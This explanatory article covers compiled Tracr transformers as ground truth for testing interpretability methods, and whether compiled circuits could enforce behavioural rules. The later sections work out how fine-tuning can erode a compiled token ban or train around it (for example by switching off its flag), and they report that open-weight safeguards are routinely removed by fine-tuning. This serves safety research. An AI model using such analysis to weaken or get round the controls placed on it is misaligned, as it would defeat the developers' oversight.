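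Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, built a method that may well depend on this tidiness. They trained a transformer to read the weights of a compiled network and write the RASP program it came from. Tracr made training data easy to produce, because they could generate random programs and compile them. This gave them about 533,000 pairs of programs and weights, with programs of 5 to 12 lines. The decompiler treats each weight matrix as one token and writes the program piece by piece, much as a speech recognition model turns sound into text.

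On 1,000 new programs, the results were:

| Result | Share of programs |
|---|---|
| The output was valid code | 91% |
| It behaved the same as the original program | 73% |
| It was identical to the original program | 26% |

The decompiler got the mechanism right for somewhere between 26% and 73% of the networks. Some of the programs that weren't identical differed only trivially, for example by taking the absolute value of a number that is never negative. But two programs can give the same answers by different methods. In a sample of 10,000 of the random programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, while only about 5% had the same code as another. Matching behaviour is therefore rather weak evidence that the decompiler recovered the correct mechanism.

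Thurnherr and Riesen doubt that their decompiler is useful in practice yet. Trained weights are dense and unstructured, unlike anything in its training data. The decompiler also has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it can read, a ratio that would be impractical for a large language model. Even a correct RASP program of 5 to 12 lines can take a person several minutes to understand. They suggest training the decompiler on compressed Tracr models, whose weights look more like trained ones, or giving it an easier task such as detecting backdoors. The D-RASP method of Huang and colleagues avoids the problem with trained weights because it works on normally trained transformers, though only small ones so far.

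Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that compiled models are suitable for testing methods but not for developing them. They reason that a method that can handle trained transformers should also handle Tracr's much simpler ones, so failing the test counts against a method even though passing it proves little. This argument is reasonable for methods that only replace values and observe the output, but less so for methods that rely on typical features of trained networks. For example, a gradient-based method could fail on a compiled attention head because the gradients through the head's attention scores are almost zero.

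### InterpBench's ordinary-looking weights

With InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues tried to combine a known mechanism with realistic weights. For 85 of its 86 models, they compiled a program with Tracr and then trained a new, ordinary transformer to work the same way. The last model follows a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit for names.

The new network gets none of the compiled weights. The researchers decide in advance which of its heads and feed-forward layers should correspond to which parts of the compiled model. They also give it up to four heads per layer, usually more than the program needs, so that some heads should have nothing to do. Training then has three objectives, which the fraction program can illustrate:

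- On x a c x, the network should answer 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.
- If the researchers replace the output of the layer that computes `is_x` with its output on a x x c, the answer should change to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, just as it does in the compiled model.
- If they replace the output of a head that should have nothing to do, the answer should stay the same.

Gupta and colleagues added the last objective to an existing method, interchange intervention training. Networks trained without it gave the right answers and responded correctly to changes in the chosen parts, but the supposedly idle parts also affected the output. With the added objective, replacing one idle part changed at most 9% of the answers in any of the 16 models they examined closely, and almost none in most of them.

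The InterpBench weights do look more natural than Tracr's. For the fraction program, the KL divergence between the model's weight distribution and that of a normally trained network was 6.87 for the Tracr model and 0.16 for the InterpBench model. For most programs, the circuits were also harder to find with ACDC in the InterpBench model than in the Tracr model, which supports the objection that compiled models are too easy a test.

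The labels for which parts of a compiled model matter are imperfect, however. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the parts labelled idle with their average values at once, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. On the fraction program, accuracy fell to zero when answers had to be within 0.05 of the correct value, and reached 84% only when errors of up to 0.25 were allowed, a wide margin for a number between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing so many values at once can disturb any network, but the parts labelled idle also seem to contribute something the other parts rely on.

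They used the 16 models to compare five methods of circuit discovery. Two of these were versions of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once. The table gives the probability that ACDC's AUC on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's on another randomly chosen model, with ties counted as half:

| Method compared with ACDC | Probability that ACDC scores higher |
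|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 91% |
| Subnetwork Probing on nodes | 74% |
| Edge attribution patching with gradients averaged over several steps | 56% |
| Subnetwork Probing on edges | 54% |

ACDC was clearly better than the methods in the first two rows. Earlier tests by Conmy and colleagues, though, had found no clear difference between ACDC and Subnetwork Probing. The differences in the last two rows were small, and the one for averaged gradients wasn't statistically significant.

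Some of ACDC's lead may come from how InterpBench's models were made. Gupta and colleagues noticed that these models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the networks responded perfectly to every replacement. Small gradients put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they might not have on an ordinary network. This also weakens the claim that InterpBench is a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on it will also fail on large language models.

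The models are small, and each carries out a single algorithm, whereas a language model uses the same weights for thousands of tasks. Many of the programs added after this comparison only change each number separately, for example by squaring it or checking whether it is prime, which Tracr can do with a lookup table in one feed-forward layer.

Partly compiled networks, such as the Cajal transformer, and models trained to imitate a program, as in *Tracr-Injection*, also help answer the objection that compiled models are unrealistic. Both let researchers test whether an interpretability method can find a known program in a more realistic network. However, the ground truth covers only that program, not the rest of what the network learns, and researchers must first check that the network uses the program.

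### Testing the features that methods find

Many interpretability researchers look for features, which are directions in a network's internal vectors that stand for particular concepts. Sparse autoencoders are designed to find features by learning a large dictionary of directions and rebuilding each internal vector from only a few of them. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders because their models have too few features for the results to mean much.

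*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested interpretability methods on trained language models with up to 8 billion parameters. It named a variable that the model ought to compute, used each method to find where the model stores it, and checked whether changing the stored value changed the answer as expected. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's individual neurons, and a method trained on labelled examples did best. None of these language models has a known circuit, so for circuit discovery *MIB* added a model trained in the style of InterpBench, whose known circuit made it possible to calculate AUCs.

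*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gets ground truth from the network's design instead of from a program. Each feed-forward layer activates only a fixed number of neurons at a time, and its output is the sum of one vector for each active neuron. These vectors are what a sparse autoencoder should find. The paper compared a sparse autoencoder with a transcoder, which learns to imitate the whole layer and is trained on the layer's input as well as its output. The sparse autoencoder's final error was 3.8 times the transcoder's, and the transcoder's closest matches to the true vectors had an average cosine similarity 53% higher than the sparse autoencoder's. Access to the layer's input may explain much of the transcoder's advantage. The test covers only whether a method finds the right vectors, because nobody specified what the neurons should mean.

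### Calibrating a method before using it on trained models

One of the best uses of compiled models so far is in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, which tests whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying it. The method makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, then checks whether one network's internal vectors are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. If they aren't, the two networks probably share an algorithm.

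To calibrate a measure of similarity between networks, the researchers wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count. The researchers used InterpBench's training method to make 100 networks for each program, all with an accuracy of at least 96%. On a scale from 0 to 1, networks that followed the same program had high similarity scores. The average score was 0.43 between networks that followed different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

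The researchers then used the method on GPT-2 and Pythia models that complete sentences with names. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This agreement with independent findings makes the test on compiled models much more convincing.

### From test case to prior

The Tracr models in these tests are never trained, so the results don't show that compiled weights make a good prior. Some of the properties that make these models convenient test cases, such as their very sharp attention, would be a disadvantage if they were trained.

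InterpBench does involve training, but it trains a new model to match the compiled one instead of starting from the compiled weights. Its results show that ordinary-looking weights can carry out many of these programs, so a human-written mechanism doesn't have to be sparse or give each variable its own direction. However, normal training rewards only the correct final answer, while InterpBench's training also rewards the correct response whenever internal activations are replaced.

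In the networks trained without the extra objective, other parts still influenced the answer even though training had forced the chosen parts to calculate correctly. Ordinary training does even less to prevent this, so a network with a compiled prior could learn to work around the compiled component.

These tests can still help researchers who study priors and need reliable ways to tell whether a trained network uses its compiled component. A good place to start would be the transformer that Jain and colleagues compiled to count a's and then fine-tuned to count b's. Its original circuit is known, so researchers could run ACDC on it before and after fine-tuning to see which edges had changed. They would need to use both kinds of replacement, because substituting values from another input could make a connection that carries only positions look unused even when the counter still depends on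 it.

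## Whether compiled circuits could enforce rules of behaviour

An arithmetic circuit is useful even if the model occasionally ignores it, but a single failure can defeat the purpose of a behavioural rule. A compiled rule would need four things:

- Somebody can write its condition as a program.
- The circuit can read whatever the condition refers to, which in a language model usually means features the model has learned.
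- The circuit affects every path by which the forbidden output could appear.
- The rule keeps working when somebody trains the model further.

### Banning one token

The simplest case is a ban on a single token. Suppose a model must not write a certain token while a flag is on, where the flag is an entry in the residual stream that holds 1 or 0. The model gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the forbidden token has score s and probability p, its odds are

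p/(1 − p) = eˢ / (the sum of e^score over all other tokens)

A single compiled weight can subtract 20 from s whenever the flag is 1, which multiplies the token's odds by e⁻²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. A token that had a 50% chance of coming next would then appear about once in 500 million tries, and one that had a 99% chance would appear about once in 5 million.

Telling a model not to use a word is much less reliable. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The model broke the ban in 5% of samples when it would otherwise have given the forbidden word a probability below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was 80% or more.

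However, banning a token doesn't fully ban the word. If "doctor" is one token, the model may still be able to write "doc" followed by "tor". *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) describes an output layer that allows only the standard way of splitting a text into tokens, which would prevent this. The developer could also ban the capitalised form and the plural, but the circuit would still allow "physician" and any phrase with the same meaning.

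### Rules that a computer can check

Some rules about actions are as precise as a ban on a token. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had two language models write the weights of a small network that drives a simulated taxi. The taxi had to complete two jobs, and until it had done so, it could never carry a passenger while its fuel was below 4 units. The network receives the fuel level and the presence of a passenger as inputs, so the condition doesn't depend on any learned features. A program called a model checker went through every state the taxi could reach and calculated the probability that it would obey the rule.

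All six runs ended with a network that obeyed the rule with probability 1. The rule wasn't very demanding, since four of six networks written without it also obeyed it. In one run, the language model edited the weights to match a list of the best actions. The edit raised the share of states in which the network chose a best action from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the probability of obeying the rule fell from 1 to 0. This can happen because accuracy is an average over all the states, while one bad decision on the taxi's route can be enough to break a rule. The model checker detected the failure, and one more edit fixed it.

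In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) proved that 12 of 15 written networks give the specified answer on every permitted input. One of the 12 validates 16-digit card numbers and has 10¹⁶ possible inputs. Another network gave the wrong weekday for every date until the researchers corrected a constant that the language model had reproduced incorrectly.

A proof that a compiled circuit meets its specification does not show that the specification is right. One compiled network finds shortest paths exactly for distances up to 4,096, but it reports 4,096 for anything longer, without warning. A behavioural rule with a gap in its wording could also fail without warning. The proofs also assume 32-bit arithmetic, while most language models run in 16-bit formats. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that, for a rule that stands alone, running the program itself is simpler.

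### From words to concepts

Most of the rules people want for language models are about meaning, which is much harder to specify. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, studied the difference with the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using a list of related words. They gave 194 Italian cards to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and enforced the ban in several ways:

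| How the researchers enforced the ban | Descriptions that followed the rules |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 34.0% |
| An instruction in the prompt | 91.2% |
| Masking the banned tokens in advance | 98.5% |
| Checking each finished word and going back if necessary | 96.4% |
| Suppressing learned features for the banned words | 55.7% |

Masking sets a token's score to minus infinity, so the model can't choose it. Almost all of the few failures with masking were descriptions that used the answer word, which is against the rules of Taboo but wasn't on the list of banned words.

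People then read descriptions by Gemma and a second model and guessed the words. They were right 38.1% of the time when the researchers had blocked words while the models were writing, compared with 23.4% when the ban was only in the prompt. The stricter ban therefore made the idea easier to recognise, possibly because it forced the models to paraphrase more precisely. Although this helps in a game of Taboo, it is a problem for a developer who wants to keep a subject out of the text by banning words.

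Masking also blocked many harmless words. To catch related forms, the researchers banned any token that shared a beginning with a banned word, an average of 469 tokens per card. One card listed the phrase "per la miseria", which blocked 2,171 tokens because it contains the Italian words for "for" and "the".

The last row of the table shows an attempt to work with concepts directly. For each banned word, the researchers found the sparse autoencoder feature that responded to it most strongly, then pushed the residual stream away from that feature. The model still used many of the banned words, and people guessed 31.0% of the answers. This doesn't directly test a compiled rule, which would read such features instead of suppressing them. But it suggests that finding a feature that responds to a concept isn't enough to control whether the model expresses it.

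A rule might require a model to refuse to give a legal opinion unless a lawyer will review it. The logic of this rule is easy to compile. Sah grafted circuits for three-input logical formulas into pretrained models, using the same method as for arithmetic, and they were right in all 1,728 test cases. But nobody can write a program over tokens that identifies requests for a legal opinion, so a trained detector has to provide that input to the circuit.

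If the detector recognises 95% of such requests, the circuit enforces the rule almost perfectly for those and does nothing about the rest. The rule then fails for one request in 20, even though the compiled part fails only once in 500 million tries. Any guarantee covers only what happens after the flag is set correctly. The failure rate could be much higher among users who keep rewording a request until it works.

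A flag for harm has the same problem, and a flag for deception would be even harder to build. Whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the system represents as true and what it is trying to make the reader believe, so the same sentence can be a lie in one conversation and an honest mistake in another.

*C-ΔΘ* (2026) finds a small circuit that the model already uses for refusals, then changes only that circuit's weights so that the model refuses a chosen kind of request, such as one for a legal opinion. This method needs no written condition and may suit fuzzy concepts better than a compiled rule, but there is no program to check the result against.

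### Behavioural rules written into Gemma

No published experiment seems to have compiled a behavioural rule from a program into a language model and then tested whether the model obeys it. The closest is a benchmark in which language models edit the weights of Gemma 3 4B. von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues (2026), in *IWIBench*, let the editors read and change weights, run Gemma, and inspect its predictions, but not use gradients. They then tested each edited model on new questions. The score multiplies the improvement on the rule by the share of other answers that stayed correct, so a perfect edit scores 1 and an edit that achieves nothing scores 0:

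| Rule | Test questions | Passed before editing | Best editor's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid certain words but still answer correctly | 6 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Refuse to state one particular fact | 9 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Don't accept a user's false suggestion | 192 | 98 | 0.50 |
| Give extracted information in a set format | 192 | 0 | 0 |

The first two results are impressive, but they are based on only a handful of questions. Only GPT-6.1 Sol at its highest reasoning setting got a perfect score for withholding facts, and six of the ten editor configurations never managed to withhold them.

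The last two rules require Gemma to recognise a kind of situation, and the editors did much worse on them. GPT-6 Astra got Gemma to use the set format for practice questions that began "Identify this person's name". When the test questions began "Extract the person's name", Gemma gave the right name in the wrong format all 64 times. Similarly, the edits in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) worked across different wordings only if the editor knew in advance that those wordings would count towards its score.

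Astra's attempt to ban "doctor" and "teacher" shows how many ways a model can still produce a banned word's meaning. With "doctor" suppressed, Gemma output "Doc", then "Phys" after another edit, and only later "physician". Similarly, "teacher" became "Teach" and then "Instructor". The capitalised forms needed separate edits.

All of Astra's final edits changed the matrix that turns residual vectors into token scores. This matrix is a good place for a word ban because it scores every token the model writes. (Gemma also uses it to turn input tokens into vectors, so an edit there can change how the model reads a word.) A rule about a concept has no equivalent place to edit, since the model can express the concept through many ordinary words, as in Ray's example of the story about a knife.

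These edits aren't compiled rules, because von Csefalvay and colleagues found them by trial and error and had no program to match. They also didn't train Gemma any further, so nobody knows how long the edits would last under further training.

### Undoing the ban by training

The token ban is simple enough to work out what later training would do to it. Suppose the new training text contains the forbidden token at a place where the flag is on. The loss there is L = −ln p, and its gradient with respect to the token's score is

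dL/ds = −(1/p) × p(1 − p) = p − 1

Since p is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, the gradient is almost exactly −1, its largest possible magnitude. Tracr's sharp attention gets almost no gradient, but here the logarithm in the loss cancels the small p, as cross-entropy did for KBANN.

If gradient descent could change s directly with a learning rate of 0.01, the token would be back to a 50% chance after about 2,100 such examples. In a real model, s is the dot product of the token's output vector and the residual vector h, so a step on the output vector changes s |h|² times as much. If |h|² is 100 and h stays about the same, about 21 examples are enough.

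If the forbidden token never appears in the new text while the flag is on, the gradient is at most p and pushes the score slightly further down, so only weight decay weakens the ban. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, the 20 shrinks to 7.4 after 10,000 steps, and odds that started at 1 are then about 6 × 10⁻⁴. Fine-tuning usually uses much lower learning rates, and at 0.00001 the 20 shrinks only to 19.8.

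A compiled token ban should therefore survive most fine-tuning on unrelated text, as long as the flag keeps working. This would be an advantage over learned safety behaviour, which developers can accidentally remove when they fine-tune a model for something else, as Jain and colleagues warn.

Freezing the compiled weight prevents the decay, but the rest of the network can still work around the ban. The token's total score is the model's own score minus 20, and the gradient for the model's own score is still about −1. Training can raise that score by 20 wherever the flag is on. It can also turn the flag off. If the flag has the value f, the circuit adds −20f to the score, so

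dL/df = (p − 1) × (−20) ≈ 20

The gradient pushes the flag down 20 times as strongly as it pushes the score up. A hard threshold between the learned detector and the flag would block this gradient, but training could still change the detector's input features until it no longer detected the concept. Hand-set attention masks can last because almost no gradient reaches them, but a ban on an output token lacks that protection.

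Making the weights more tolerant of noise may not help much either. Lehmann asked language models to write game-playing networks that could tolerate random noise. Two of the three models succeeded, and their networks withstood about 10,000 times as much noise as ordinary written ones. But the first PPO update on these networks was 10 to 100 times larger than usual and still removed most of their ability. Plain gradient descent with small steps did less damage to the ordinary written networks, but still cut their success rate from 50% to between 22% and 25%.

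Developers who want to keep a rule can include it in the training objective. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) proposes a constraint that preserves the internal features responsible for safe behaviour while the model continues to learn. This might work well with a compiled rule, because the developer knows exactly which values to preserve. It won't help if the person training the model wants to remove the rule.

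### Safeguards in models that anyone can download

Deliberate removal is mainly a problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They also say that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal difficult.

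Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model resist later fine-tuning. Such methods remain brittle, according to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026). They have also been hard to compare, because each study chose its own tests and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) applies the same nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences.

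Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it, has worked better for some purposes. The models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) appeared to resist more adversarial fine-tuning than was tried in any earlier study, although the studies differ too much for a precise comparison. Casper and colleagues say the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

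This protection seems to last when the filter covers a whole field of knowledge, such as biology that could help someone cause serious harm. Even then, success depends on how the filtering is done, and one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering doesn't produce lasting safeguards against simpler tendencies, such as using toxic language or answering harmful requests.

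A compiled rule would control how a model tends to behave but leave its knowledge in place. Anyone who removed the rule could use that knowledge immediately, whereas a model trained on filtered data would first have to learn the missing material. A compiled rule might be easier to remove than a learned one, because the tidy structure that helps an auditor find the circuit would also help someone delete it.

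### Rules kept outside the weights

Developers can also enforce rules without changing the weights. An output filter blocks answers that break a rule. Constrained decoding, like the masking in the Taboo experiment, prevents the model from choosing forbidden tokens. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) points out that fine-tuning never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero, whereas removing the token during decoding always enforces the ban.

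Removing tokens one at a time distorts what the model writes. Suppose a sentence is equally likely to start with A or B, and the model would write the banned word 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. Among the sentences without the banned word, only 10% start with A. But constrained decoding changes nothing until the banned word is about to appear, so half the sentences still start with A, and the model then has to finish them in ways it gave a low probability. A compiled ban on token scores causes the same distortion. A filter that rejects whole answers and has the model generate new ones avoids it, but in this example it would reject half the answers.

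A constraint can also be part of the network's architecture. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* fine-tunes a language model with an output layer that enforces a constraint whatever values the weights have. A token ban could work the same way, with a mask of minus infinity in the output layer. Training can offset a frozen −20 by raising the token's score elsewhere, but no finite increase can offset minus infinity.

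When a company runs a model on its own computers, a filter or mask is usually the better choice, because the company can update it without changing the model and users can't remove it. *C-ΔΘ* argues that changing the weights avoids the need for extra controls while the model runs, but for a token ban this saves very little, since a mask takes almost no compute.

The case for putting the rule in the weights is stronger for open-weight models. Casper and colleagues note that users can trivially disable an external filter, and some may never install it. A compiled rule is part of the model file, so anyone who downloads the weights also gets the rule. Adding a circuit also doesn't have to disturb a model's existing safeguards. In Sah's safety test, the models refused every harmful request both before and after he added the arithmetic circuits.

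People can also inspect a rule in the weights. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* concludes that its direct edits were easier to read than fine-tuning but no more accurate. A company building on somebody else's model could check whether a compiled circuit's weights had changed and whether the output still depended on the flag. Circuits written into a model can carry unwanted behaviour, so inspection is worthwhile even for people who don't want a compiled rule.

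Compiled rules work best when both the condition and the forbidden action consist of tokens. For example, an AI agent might start every payment with a particular token, and the surrounding software might insert another token when the user confirms. A compiled attention head could detect the confirmation token and block the payment token until it appears. This rule needs no learned features, and the agent can't make a payment without the blocked token. The rule should also survive fine-tuning on data that contains no unconfirmed payments. But the payment software could make the same check itself, and fine-tuning the model wouldn't affect that check.
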